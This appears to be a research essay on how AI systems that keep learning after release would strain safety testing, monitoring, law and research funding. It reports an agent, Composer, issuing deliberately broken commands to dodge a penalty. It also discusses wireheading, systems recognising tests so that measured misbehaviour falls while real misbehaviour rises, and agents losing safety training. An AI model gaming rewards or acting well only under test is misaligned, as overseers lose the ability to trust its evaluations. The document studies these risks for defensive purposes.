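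A system that keeps learning from rewards and understands where they come from might interfere with the rewards instead of doing the work, which researchers call wireheading. Composer's deliberately broken commands were similar but milder, since they avoided a penalty without solving the user's problem. A reader of Subramani and colleagues' essay thought wireheading quite likely in learning systems. The reply was that a model can also tamper with its reward during ordinary training, and that a learning system need not have access to its reward mechanism at all. Continual learning would still give a system more time to gain that access, and the effects of any success would last.

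### What would become safer

Some risks would shrink. If a system stored its lessons in plain language, monitors could read what it knew as well as what it was doing. What an agent chooses to remember may be a better guide to its values than its answers to questions, because it is harder to fake. For example, if a shop agent kept notes on which rules its owner never checked, those notes would reveal something about its values that a questionnaire might miss.

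Developers could also correct mistakes sooner. When a fixed model misbehaves in an unexpected situation, they usually add a line to its instructions. A learning system could practise the right response and retain it, and pooled learning would spread the correction to every copy. Subramani and colleagues caution that methods good at teaching skills may not be equally good at teaching values. Shao and colleagues measured partial recoveries, which suggests that this caution is justified.

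Memory would help systems account for their actions. Some developers train models to confess to misconduct, but OpenAI's reasoning models lose their earlier reasoning once they have answered, so a model may have to explain a decision without a record of how it was made. A system that remembered its reasoning could give a fuller explanation, if it was honest. Systems that supervise an agent could also improve by learning to recognize new forms of misconduct as the agent learns its job.

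Learning systems might speed up safety research. Researchers often build deliberately flawed models to study a flaw, and one survey respondent thought continual learning would make these easier to create. Another expected the opposite, because a model that keeps changing is in effect many different models, and a result about one may not hold for the next.

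## Tests, safety arguments and laws that assume a fixed model

A model that keeps changing would also cause problems for pre-release testing, because testers examine one version and assume that people will use the same one. Safety tests, company reports, arguments that a model is safe enough to deploy, and much of the law all depend on this assumption.

### Where the assumption comes in

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a government institute receives a model from its developer, tests it and reports on its abilities and risks. The report still applies when the developer deploys the model, because the model hasn't changed since the tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues split the assumption of a fixed model into two parts: the model will respond to a given input next month as it does today, and it will respond to one user as it does to another. Developers often test several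 variants, including some without safety training, but each variant is fixed too.

A company's model card or risk report likewise describes a model as it was on a certain date. The company's argument for releasing the model is roughly that the tested version rarely caused harm, the tests resembled real use, and people will use the tested version, so harm in use should also be rare. Critics mostly dispute that the tests resembled real use. Companies hardly need to defend the claim that people will use the tested version when the weights are fixed, because it is then almost automatically true, but they do need to defend it if the system keeps learning.

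*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of evidence about a system that keeps changing. Testing one version supports a claim about that version, and comparing results before and after an update supports one about that update. Only tests across a long series of updates can reveal a slow decline or a fault that returns after a repair.

The assumption that a model's behavior stays fixed was never quite true, even for models that don't keep learning. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that memory settings, instructions and access to information can all change what such a model does from one session to the next. But these changes don't alter the weights, and testers can copy the settings.

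### Why a test result expires

CodeBot, the Oxford initiative's hypothetical programming assistant, passes its tests and then learns from its users for six months. Some users are security researchers with good reasons to discuss break-in methods, so CodeBot gets better at hacking. Others object when it refuses a request, and most of these are honest programmers in a hurry, so CodeBot learns to refuse less often. Its original test results on hacking and refusals are now wrong, even though nobody attacked it. CodeBot can also forget parts of its safety training.

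To predict how a system will behave after six months, testers would have to give it six months of memories. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that they could probably invent enough material, but not the chains of cause and effect that build up in real use. In the accounts office, a dispute in February might lead to a new rule in March, which an employee then relies on in June. Invented notes would have to fit together in the same way across thousands of entries. Simulated users can show whether a system grows more certain about something it never settled, but not whether a real person would come to depend on it.

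If learning stays on during repeated tests, the system may also learn to pass the tests instead of learning to be safe. Testers can avoid this by testing a copy with its learning switched off and then deleting the copy, but that method doesn't show how the system learns. The benchmark of Asawa and colleagues has to leave learning on because it measures learning. Testers therefore need to let a copy learn for a while, pause it, test it, and keep all of this separate from the system in use.

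Some developers filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. A fixed model may still find the material online, but it can take in only so much in one session. A system that keeps learning could study it for months. The developer could also filter what the system learns in use, but a hostile user could supply the material in small, innocent-looking pieces. These are harder to catch than a suspicious dataset that a customer uploads all at once for custom training. Filtering out information about the system's own safeguards has the same weakness. Filtering the original data would still help shape the model's early tendencies.

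Monitoring a system in use can catch some of what tests miss, but developers usually adjust their monitors to the tested version, so the monitors can go out of date too.

### If the system recognises the test

Leading models can often tell a test from real use. This is already a problem with fixed weights, and continual learning could make it worse. A system that has done months of real work has more to compare a test with, and might notice that customers rarely ask formal questions in a systematic order. It might also notice that the memories it was given for the test are inconsistent.

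Suppose a system misbehaves in a share $x$ of real tasks, recognises a share $r$ of tests, and always behaves well in those. Testers will then measure a rate of

$$(1-r)\,x$$

Suppose $x$ is 1% and $r$ is 20% at release, so the measured rate is 0.8%. Six months later, $x$ has risen to 3% and $r$ to 80%, so the measured rate is 0.6%. The testers would see a small improvement even though misbehaviour had tripled.

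The two problems can compound, because changes in the system make the old test result out of date and its recognition of tests makes the new one misleading. Testers could compare a fixed model's behavior in tests and in real use once, then correct later results for the difference. With a learning system, that correction would also go out of date. The numbers here are invented, and learned recognition is a scenario in the Oxford essay, not an experimental finding.

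*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a partial remedy from OpenAI. Researchers run a new model in contexts taken from real use, which contain few of the cues that give a test away. They count how often the model misbehaves and use the result to forecast the rate after release, which they can then check against the observed rate. If a developer repeated this comparison every month, a growing gap between the two rates would be a warning that tests no longer reflected real use. But testing a system with memories from a customer's real use means copying that customer's private information, and some customers would refuse.

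A test score can mislead even if the system doesn't recognise that it is being tested. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) gives the example of a robot that partly chooses its own tasks. If the robot avoids tasks it is likely to fail, a fixed set of tests may make it look better than it is.

### Judging the path

Pacchiardi and colleagues want testers to judge how a system's behaviour changes as it learns. Before release, testers would put many copies through long simulated histories. Some would follow a script, some would use simulated users who react to the system, and some would let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals, the testers would pause learning and run ordinary tests. The results would show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how often it develops each one. Testers could also use the results to train a program that estimates, from a system's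 current state and its next tasks, how it will behave later.

This is the best-developed of the proposed repairs, and the paper is frank about two ways it could fail. The first is that small differences may grow, as they do in the weather. If a small difference between two copies doubled every week, it would be about 1,000 times as large after ten weeks. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately would then extend a reliable forecast by only

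$$\log_2 10 \approx 3.3\ \text{weeks}$$

The other is that a system may settle into a pattern of behaviour that none of the simulated histories happened to reach. Suppose 1% of ordinary histories end badly. The chance that 300 simulated histories all end well is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$$

A set of 300 clean runs is fairly good evidence that the true share of bad runs is below 1%. But 1% of 100,000 customers' copies is still 1,000 copies, and an attacker would choose a history that the testers hadn't tried. Tests can prove that a danger exists by finding one bad run, but they can't rule it out, however many runs are clean.

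Nobody knows yet how serious either difficulty is for real systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend testing this on today's memory features, then building systems whose learning is easier to predict. For example, developers could use update rules that make small differences shrink, or limit a system's experience to what the forecasts can cover. These measures would be voluntary, and a company that adopted them might lose customers to a rival whose system learned more freely.

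### Testing at intervals

A simpler fix is to repeat the full test from time to time. Suppose the test takes two weeks and the system updates once a day. By the time the testers finish, 14 newer versions have gone into use untested. If they immediately start again with the current version, the system will be 28 updates past the last tested version just before they finish. Starting a new test every day would hold the gap at 14 updates, but 14 tests would always be running at once. With Composer's five-hour cycle, 67 versions would go into use during one two-week test. Cursor can test each version only because its checks are short.

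The developer could instead hold back each update until it has passed testing. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) describes medical AI that learns in distinct stages, so testers have clear points at which to re-examine it. But holding back updates means users always have a system that is missing recent learning, at least two weeks of it in this example.

If updates do go out untested, only a limit on drift connects the last tested version to the current one. The argument would look like this:

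$$h_{\text{now}} \le h_{\text{tested}} + L \times d$$

Here $h$ is the share of tasks in which the system does harm, $d$ is how far it has moved since the test, and $L$ is the most that one unit of movement can add to $h$. If the tested version did harm in 0.2% of tasks, the acceptable level is 1%, and $L$ is 0.1 percentage points, the system may move eight units, or about 0.29 units per update over 28 updates. Updates in random directions would partly cancel out, but updates from the same job and the same rewards probably push the same way, so a cautious developer would assume they add up.

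Nobody knows how to measure $d$ well or what $L$ is. Counting changed weights is a poor measure of $d$ because editing a tiny fraction of them can greatly change what a model can do, as GPT-6 Astra's repair of a small model showed. Measuring changes in behaviour requires more tests, which the system may recognise. The Oxford initiative suggests checking directly whether the parts of the network that produce refusals survive each update, but says the tools for this don't exist yet. The sudden collapse of the simulated customer-service agent suggests that $L$ may not be constant.

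Rollback, or restoring an earlier version, limits the damage when something goes wrong. At two bytes a weight, 28 daily copies of a trillion-weight model take up 56 terabytes, which an AI company can easily afford. Keeping 28 full copies for each of 100,000 customers would take 5.6 million terabytes, so developers would probably have to store each customer's lessons in a small add-on. Rollback also discards good lessons along with bad ones, and it can't recall a leaked file or remove a lesson that has already reached other copies. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) includes the milder option of suspending updates to a system's memory.

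### What the law counts as a new model

Wilf-Townsend (2025), a law professor at Georgetown University, argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that continual learning could badly undermine laws that treat a model as a finished product. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both use the amount of computing power spent on training to decide which models need the strictest rules. If customers' copies keep gaining abilities, that amount becomes a worse guide to what a model can do. As passed in 2025, SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model, wording that suits a large new release better than many small updates.

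The EU treats general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, differently from AI systems for particular high-risk uses, such as hiring. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count everything the developer does to a general-purpose model after the main training run starts as part of the same model, even if the developer updates it every day for years. The developer must still keep its documentation up to date, and for the most powerful models it must assess and reduce serious risks throughout the model's life. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. The guidelines call for fuller assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions, but don't specify how this would work for a system that changes daily.

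Somebody else who modifies a model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Ordinary use would almost never reach that level. Suppose the developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and a customer's copy learns from 10 million tokens a day at the same cost per token. Reaching one third would take

$$\frac{5\ \text{trillion}}{10\ \text{million}} = 500{,}000\ \text{days}$$

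or nearly 1,400 years. The copy could become dangerous long before that. The Commission presents the figure as an indication and the guidelines as non-binding, so it could still decide that a smaller change was significant.

For high-risk systems, the AI Act comes much closer to anticipating continual learning. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a "substantial modification" turns a system into a new one that needs a new assessment. Changes that a system learns in use don't count as substantial if the provider (the company legally responsible for the system) planned for them in the original assessment and they stay within the limits set there. In effect, the provider proposes its own drift limit, and it has a reason to propose a wide one, since that saves it from repeating the assessment later.

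| Change | Does it count as new? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates its own general-purpose model | No | The developer |
| A customer modifies such a model, using up to a third of the original compute | Normally no | Normally still the original developer, for the model |
| A high-risk system learns within the limits assessed at the start | No | Its provider |
| Somebody changes a high-risk system beyond those limits | Yes | Whoever made the change |

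The last two rows miss cases where a combination of AI systems changes substantially although no single system in it does. CERRE gives a hospital example. One AI system rates how risky an operation would be for each patient, and two others, from different companies, use the rating to advise on anaesthetics and to set alarms on the ward. An update to the first system stays within its declared limits and makes it more accurate. But the update also slightly changes what the ratings mean, so the alarms may work less well even though nobody has changed them.

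Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to August 2028 for safety components in products. Systems in service before the rules apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether what a system learns counts as a design change. The Act requires the Commission to publish guidance on substantial modification, which it was still preparing in June.

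### Who answers for a customer's copy

Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that carefully prevents its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers. An insurance agent uses it for months and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change but had little chance of noticing it. The developer knows the most about such risks but no longer controls what the model learns, while the software company knows the insurance business and sold the tool. Wilf-Townsend doesn't say which of the three should be liable, though he sees a strong case for holding users liable if they deliberately train a model to break the law.

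EU rules would only partly determine who is responsible. If the tool counted as high-risk and its learning stayed within the declared limits, the software company would normally remain responsible as the provider. If the learning went further, a court would have to decide whether using a system that learns amounts to modifying it. For general-purpose models, the Commission says that control of the weights may be an important factor. That would suggest that the developer is responsible when it hosts the customer's copy, and that the customer is responsible when the copy runs on the customer's own computers. A log of what the system learned, and from whom, would make such cases much easier to settle, but it would also record the clients' affairs in detail.

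### How much would survive

If systems store their lessons as text and developers limit how much they can store, most current arrangements could continue, because the weights don't change after testing. A tester can load a customer's actual notes into a copy of the model and run the usual tests, and a filter can check the notes the system keeps as well as the inputs it receives. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses cautious optimism that ordinary tests would be good enough for such systems.

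This is a good reply, and it describes nearly all the products of 2026. But a system that learns only from text can still become less safe. The programming agent that became much less likely to refuse harmful requests had learned only from written summaries. Testers would still have to repeat their tests with realistic notes, and more often as the notes grew.

The reply also depends on companies keeping to the safer design. According to the same essay, companies are somewhat unlikely to release systems whose updates are both unlimited and unreadable, and will more likely use them internally and release tested, fixed copies from time to time. Freely available models with unlimited updates would probably appear anyway once the methods spread, and if they worked much better, companies would be under pressure to release similar ones. Until then, the fixed-model assumption would hold for the models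 companies release but not for those they use internally, to which outside testers have the least access. The EU guidelines cover a model used only internally if that use is essential to a product or service the company provides to others. It is much less clear whether using a model for research on the company's next one would qualify.

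## Setting plans and research priorities without knowing the date

Better tests and laws for systems that keep learning would take years to develop, and nobody knows whether such systems are two years away or twenty. Developers, funders and governments still have to divide their money and attention, and a forecast alone isn't enough to decide how. Sarma and colleagues point out that two people who accept the same probability may choose differently because they have different aims, options and budgets. A minister also can't work out from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular policy would change it. The researchers would like forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the expected date would move under a different investment policy.

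### Four ways to decide

The most obvious method is to weight each scenario by its probability. A funder that sees a 35% chance that somebody solves continual learning by the end of 2029 would give that scenario about a third of its attention. This keeps the funder from spending its whole budget on one vivid scenario. But the probabilities are uncertain (the methods behind that 35% gave estimates from 7.5% to 55%), and weighting by probability alone ignores how much good the work would do in each scenario.

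Some planners therefore give extra weight to early dates. If learning systems arrive in 2028, people already in the field will have done most of the safety work on them. If they arrive in 2036, a much larger field will have had eight more years, and this year's work will be a small part of the total. Suppose 2,000 researcher-years of work come before an early arrival and 20,000 before a late one, and that the value of the work grows with the logarithm of the total. One more year of work now is then worth ten times as much in the early case. Even if the early case has only a 20% chance, it accounts for

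$$\frac{0.2\times10}{0.2\times10+0.8\times1}\approx 71\%$$

of what that year of work can be expected to achieve.

The calculation assumes that research can still change the outcome in 2028. If research is only a fifth as likely to help then, because companies have no time to adopt the results, the share falls to 33%. Training new researchers also helps mostly in the late case. Sarma and colleagues add that hasty rules can favour large companies over small ones and hold back defensive uses of AI. They say these harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the innovations that never happened. Taken to extremes, the argument that a catastrophe must be prevented would justify any amount of spending. Forecasts of early arrival may even hasten it by attracting money and talent to AI development.

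Sarma and colleagues prefer actions that do well in every scenario. Their examples for governments are technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress, and forums for international talks. These would help a government in 2030 or in 2050, whichever design succeeds. But such actions tend to be slow and mild. If AI can automate its own research next year, a programme to recruit government experts will have barely started, and strict safety requirements would have been more useful, though they make sense only if the date is near. Another drawback is that supporters of almost any project can claim it is useful in every scenario.

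The remaining method is to agree on signs in advance and act when they appear. This avoids adopting measures that may never be needed, and people who disagree about dates can still agree on what would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest matching the sign to the decision. Safety measures should follow demonstrated abilities, while help for workers can follow observed effects on jobs.

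Good signs are hard to define, however. One suggestion is to stop assuming a long wait once AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that AI "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. In more than 90% of the work, AI at least did large parts under close human direction. So that threshold has either been passed already or is about half reached, depending on what "substantially" means. Waiting for a sign also fails if the response takes longer than the warning allows, or if the sign appears inside a company that doesn't report it.

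### A funder with 100 researchers

A worked example shows how these methods interact. A funder employs 100 safety researchers and sees a 30% chance that learning systems will come before transformative AI. In that case, research on learning systems will be the useful kind. In the other 70%, the first transformative AI will be a fixed model, and research on fixed models will matter. If the value of research grows with the logarithm of the number of people doing it, the funder should choose the number $n$ working on learning systems to maximise

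$$0.3\,w\ln n + 0.7\ln(100-n)$$

where $w$ is how much the learning case matters relative to the other. The best choice is

$$n = 100\times\frac{0.3w}{0.3w+0.7}$$

If the two cases matter equally, 30 researchers should work on learning systems. If the learning case matters twice as much, perhaps because current safety methods work poorly for it, the number should rise to 46.

The probability matters less than one might fear. If the true chance were 50%, the 30/70 split would still be nearly as good as the best one, and the mistake would cost the funder about as much as losing eight of its 100 researchers. How quickly returns diminish matters more, and nobody has measured it:

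| How returns diminish | Researchers on learning systems, if the cases matter equally | If the learning case matters twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all: twice the staff achieves twice as much | 0 | 0 |
| Square root: four times the staff achieves twice as much | 16 | 42 |
| Logarithm: each doubling adds the same amount | 30 | 46 |
| Faster: each doubling adds half as much as the one before | 40 | 48 |

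Without diminishing returns, the funder should assign every researcher to whichever case has more weight. This is a reason to be suspicious of advice to bet everything on one scenario, because that means treating the hundredth researcher as no less useful than the first.

The example also ignores researchers who work for other employers. If those employers already have 900 people working on fixed models and 20 on learning systems, the field has 1,020 researchers including the funder's 100, and 30% of that is 306. All 100 of the funder's researchers should then work on learning systems. These numbers are invented, but most safety research does assume a fixed model, so accounting for other employers is probably the most important correction for a real funder.

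Funding work that helps in both cases can also be better than splitting specialists between them. Suppose generalists, such as people who build better monitoring, are 60% as useful in each case as specialists. The funder should then employ 75 generalists and 25 specialists in fixed models. The generalists count as 45 specialists in either case, so the funder has the equivalent of 45 specialists on learning systems and 70 on fixed models, compared with 30 and 70 under the split. In this example, generalists are worth hiring if they are more than half as useful as specialists, which is a precise version of the argument for robust actions.

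If the funder knew in advance which case would occur, it could put all 100 researchers on the right one. With logarithmic returns and equal importance, this would be worth as much as multiplying the staff by

$$0.3^{-0.3}\times0.7^{-0.7}\approx 1.8$$

That is a good argument for funding forecasting, although no forecaster can offer certainty. A more realistic study might have a 40% chance of raising the estimate from 30% to 60%, and a 60% chance of lowering it to 10%. It would be worth about as much as a 16% increase in staff. The funder could assign 13 of its 100 researchers to the study and still gain slightly, provided the results arrived before the others had done most of their work.

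A forecast is worth much less if it would not change the plan. With 920 researchers employed elsewhere, the funder would assign all 100 of its own to learning systems whether the chance was 30% or 60%, and would still assign 82 at 10%. Before paying for a forecast, a funder should work out how each possible answer would change its plan.

### What the researchers would work on

The group that surveyed safety researchers about continual learning has also proposed concrete projects. The one that requires the fewest resources is to clarify concepts, such as which milestones to track, their likely order, and which kind of learning would most speed up AI research. All the respondents thought this sort of work would be valuable, though they disagreed about nearly everything else.

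Researchers can study some conceptual questions with experiments. They could train a model to pursue one goal in some contexts and a conflicting goal in others, then put it in a situation where both apply and see what it does. They could also give a model a short list of principles and let it revise them, give the revised list to a fresh copy, and repeat until a copy makes no changes. Principles that survive many rounds might be a better starting point for a system that will reflect on its values for years. As a small test of how a change in beliefs affects values, researchers could train a model to believe an invented fact, such as that explorers have found a new kind of animal on the Pitcairn Islands, and check whether it gives this animal the same moral consideration as others.

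A related priority is character training that survives further learning. Today, a modest amount of additional training can override much of the character a developer intended, and some agents become less safe even when their notes come from harmless work. More durable character training would also help if models don't keep learning after release, because anyone who downloads an openly released model can retrain it.

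To keep memories readable, developers should store them as text, and it should also be clear how the system finds a memory, whether it mentions the memory in its written reasoning when it uses it, and whether people can remove one memory without disturbing the rest. One candidate method is prompt optimisation, in which a model attempts many tasks and a second model reads the scored attempts and writes better instructions for it. The first model's weights stay the same, and anyone can inspect the instructions. The method doesn't yet work as well as training the weights, and a single set of instructions may not have room for every useful lesson. Developers could still use it for the lessons that affect safety most and train the rest into the weights.

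If the weights do change, a developer could limit how much influence the changes have. The learned version writes the agent's output, and at each word the software compares its probabilities with those of the last tested version. The total difference must stay within a budget $B$:

$$\sum_t D\big(p_{\text{learned}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t}),\;p_{\text{tested}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\le B$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the output so far and $D$ is the difference at each word. Once the learned version has used up its budget, the tested version takes over. Ideally, training under this limit would teach the system to depart from the tested version only where its experience matters, such as the one line of an invoice that needs local knowledge. But a single word can do a lot of damage, and even a small budget may be enough to allow a harmful one.

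The other proposals concern measurement. One is to test systems over long simulated histories. Another is a benchmark that scores how readable a system's memories are, which might lead developers to compete on readability. Its proposers acknowledge that a score would encourage developers to pursue small improvements, when the large differences between memories stored as text and memories stored in opaque weights matter much more.

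None of this would help much if the most capable AI had a brain-like design. Steven Byrnes, who thinks such systems are much more likely than not to exist some day, describes the brain as roughly 90% learning machinery that starts out blank and 10% built-in machinery that supplies instincts, such as a baby's curiosity. An AI system built this way would have no separate training and deployment phases, and no folder of notes to read. Its developers could run fresh copies of the original to monitor the one that has been learning, but Byrnes thinks such measures come nowhere near a guarantee. Safety researchers would have to work out what the built-in part should reward, which hardly overlaps with research on language models. Under the funder's formula, even a 10% chance of this scenario would justify assigning it ten researchers out of 100, and more if few others were working on it.

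The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, covers assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems in use. This year it added a fourth area, society's resilience when prevention fails. Its main updates are about misuse, openly released models, AI that resists oversight, and the management of agents. None is specifically about learning after release, but the agenda's priorities overlap with the projects above. It calls for tests that still work when a model recognises them, safeguards that survive later retraining, and agents whose actions people can trace, understand and interrupt.

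Judged by the four methods, the Singapore agenda consists mostly of robust actions. It is as broad as one would expect of a document that rival companies and countries had to agree on. The projects on continual learning are bets on one scenario. A government with a single research budget would do well to start with the Singapore agenda, while a small foundation can probably add more by funding what that agenda leaves out.

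### Steering the choice of design

Some of these projects aim to influence which kind of learning system companies build, since early choices may be hard to reverse. Programming agents already keep their memories in text files. As more companies adopt this approach, they will write software that relies on text memories, find ways for agents to share them, and read them to work out why an agent went wrong. A method based on opaque weight changes would then have to be much better to justify switching. Similarly, developers find the written reasoning of reasoning models useful, so any design that reasons in an unreadable form would have to offer more to be worth adopting.

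Most of the surveyed researchers were sceptical. One doubted that safety researchers could make a difference at all, arguing that if one way of building learning systems works better than the others, the many people looking for it will find it. Other answers suggested that such projects would not advance safety more than capabilities. However, the group changed its proposals substantially after the survey, so these doubts may not fully apply to the final list.

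History gives some support to both sides. Training models on people's ratings made them safe enough for the general public, but probably also sped up the development of more dangerous ones. The first reasoning models made it normal for AI to reason in readable text, but probably also sped up progress. Nobody has shown whether the benefits outweighed the harms in either case. One respondent expected effective continual learning to greatly accelerate public adoption of AI, which would make companies more profitable and a pause politically harder to achieve.

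The risk of bringing learning systems forward depends on the type of project. Building a better text memory improves agents directly, and companies would copy it within weeks. A tool that helps engineers find and delete a bad memory improves safety more than ability, and it gives companies a commercial reason to stay with text memory. Publishing the experiments on bad skills and leaking instructions adds almost nothing to capability. A reasonable funder would start with the last two and ask anyone who proposes the first why it would not speed up the arrival of learning systems. If the sceptic is right that companies will adopt the best method regardless, the funder will have wasted the money but done little other harm.

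### A plan for two dates

In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that any plan should not depend on having time beyond 2027, but should still work if nothing decisive happens that year. He wants more time because he knows of no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it were built that soon. Plans must also cover later dates, because small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change when superintelligence arrives.

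The same month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a pace of development that safety work can match. He rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build the next one. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the government could use the last principle to block the training or use of a model if its abilities had passed set limits and its safeguards had not improved to match.

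Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and will wait longer if it is dissatisfied with progress on safety or security in January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). It also plans to try a 14-day wait after training ends, which is far shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require.

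A wait that begins when training ends suits a fixed model but not a system that keeps learning, because its training doesn't end. A system that updated every five hours, on the same cycle as Cursor's Composer, would change 432 times during a 90-day wait. If every update restarted the clock, the company could never use the system for research. If only the original version had to wait, the wait would reveal little about the version that researchers eventually used. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by restarting the clock only when the system's measured abilities had risen by a set amount.

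The principle that ties abilities to safeguards better meets Zvi's standard. It isn't tied to a year, so it would apply in 2027 if abilities grew quickly and would impose little burden if they didn't. Whether it works depends on who measures the abilities and who judges the safeguards. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports risk reports and audits but doubts that they would constrain companies, since a company could write a report that met the rules and revealed little. He also notes that companies have not given their embedded evaluators the full access they promised. Other critics think slowing down is not enough. Representative Greg Casar wants to outlaw AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

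In July the AI Futures Project published a long-term plan, subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of", that started with an international agreement. A month later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argued that it may be better to start with rules inside the United States. They expect such rules to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. They define "pacing" as controlling when AI above a specified level of ability is developed in a given country. This definition suits systems that keep learning, because it applies whether a system reaches that level in training or after a year at work. The proposals are tentative and came from less than a week's thinking. By November, members of the same team wanted an industry-wide pause or something close to it, followed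 by an international agreement.

A pause adopted because these systems are expected in 2027 also has to meet Zvi's second requirement. If abilities grow more slowly than expected, companies and voters will ask why the pause is still in force, and without a rule for ending it, it may collapse at the wrong moment.

### Which rules would notice later growth

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major bills before the US Congress. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and public use.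 It could also require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within stated bounds.

Other proposals rely on emergency powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to build in ways to shut their systems down. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of models that threaten catastrophic harm (Kyler, 2026, *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort*). California's government has recommended similar shutdown powers, along with continuous oversight by independent evaluators and a possible cap on the computing power that companies devote to AI doing AI research (Wiblin, *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*).

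| Proposal | Would it cover a system that grows stronger after release? |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Only if an update counts as a new release |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Perhaps, through the power to block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes, if the regulator sets bounds on growth and applies them to systems in use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, but only after officials recognise the danger |
| California's recommendations | Yes, if the evaluators repeat their tests as the system learns |

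The SAFE AI Act best fits a system that keeps learning. Its limit on capability growth works much like the drift limit that testers would need, and the bill also covers use inside AI companies, where unlimited learning is likely to appear first. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, describes it as "built to adapt as the technology changes" in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

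The bill's biggest problem is timing, as Hashim and colleagues point out. Emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If time horizons keep growing at their recent rate, they will be 32 times as long by then, or about five months of skilled work. The bill must also pass. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but President Trump has resisted measures that could hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). California may move faster, since its legislature returns on 7 December and the incoming governor has promised to follow through. Wiblin thinks that limits on AI improving itself must be in place within three to six months, or nine at most. That deadline assumes the early date, but oversight that began in 2027 would still be useful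 if learning systems arrived in 2035.

### Signs to watch

Many of the best signs would appear inside AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues want a common reporting standard for how much research and decision-making companies have handed to AI agents. One proposed measure is how long people take to remedy an agent's action. In a recent OpenAI incident, monitoring software raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. At Anthropic, people read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 records that its monitors flag each week, so a surge in flagged records could easily overwhelm the reviewers.

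The thresholds below are judgements, and the people who would have to act on them should settle their own before the signs appear.

- An experienced copy of a leading agent achieves more than half of the possible improvement over a fresh copy, where the best published result is about a quarter. Testers should then examine experienced copies before every major release.
- A public product retains one user's corrections for months without saved notes. Regulators should then define how large a gain in ability requires a new assessment, and funders should move researchers to learning systems.
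- A company starts to use a system with unlimited weight updates in its own research. It should then inform its outside evaluators and have them test the system before giving it more computing power or wider access.
- AI leads more than half of a major company's research, compared with 26% at Anthropic in August. Governments should then apply waiting periods and bounds on growth to internal models, without waiting for a release.
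- The time from a monitor's warning to a human remedy lengthens for several weeks in a row. The company should then run fewer agents, or stop their learning, until its reviewers catch up.
- A system that is not built on a language model masters unfamiliar games with about as little practice as people need. Funders should then expand the work on brain-like designs at once.
- By the end of 2029, experience still adds little to what agents can do, and fixed models do most of the AI research. Funders should then move specialists back to fixed models, and governments should keep their testing capacity but let measures designed for an early arrival expire.
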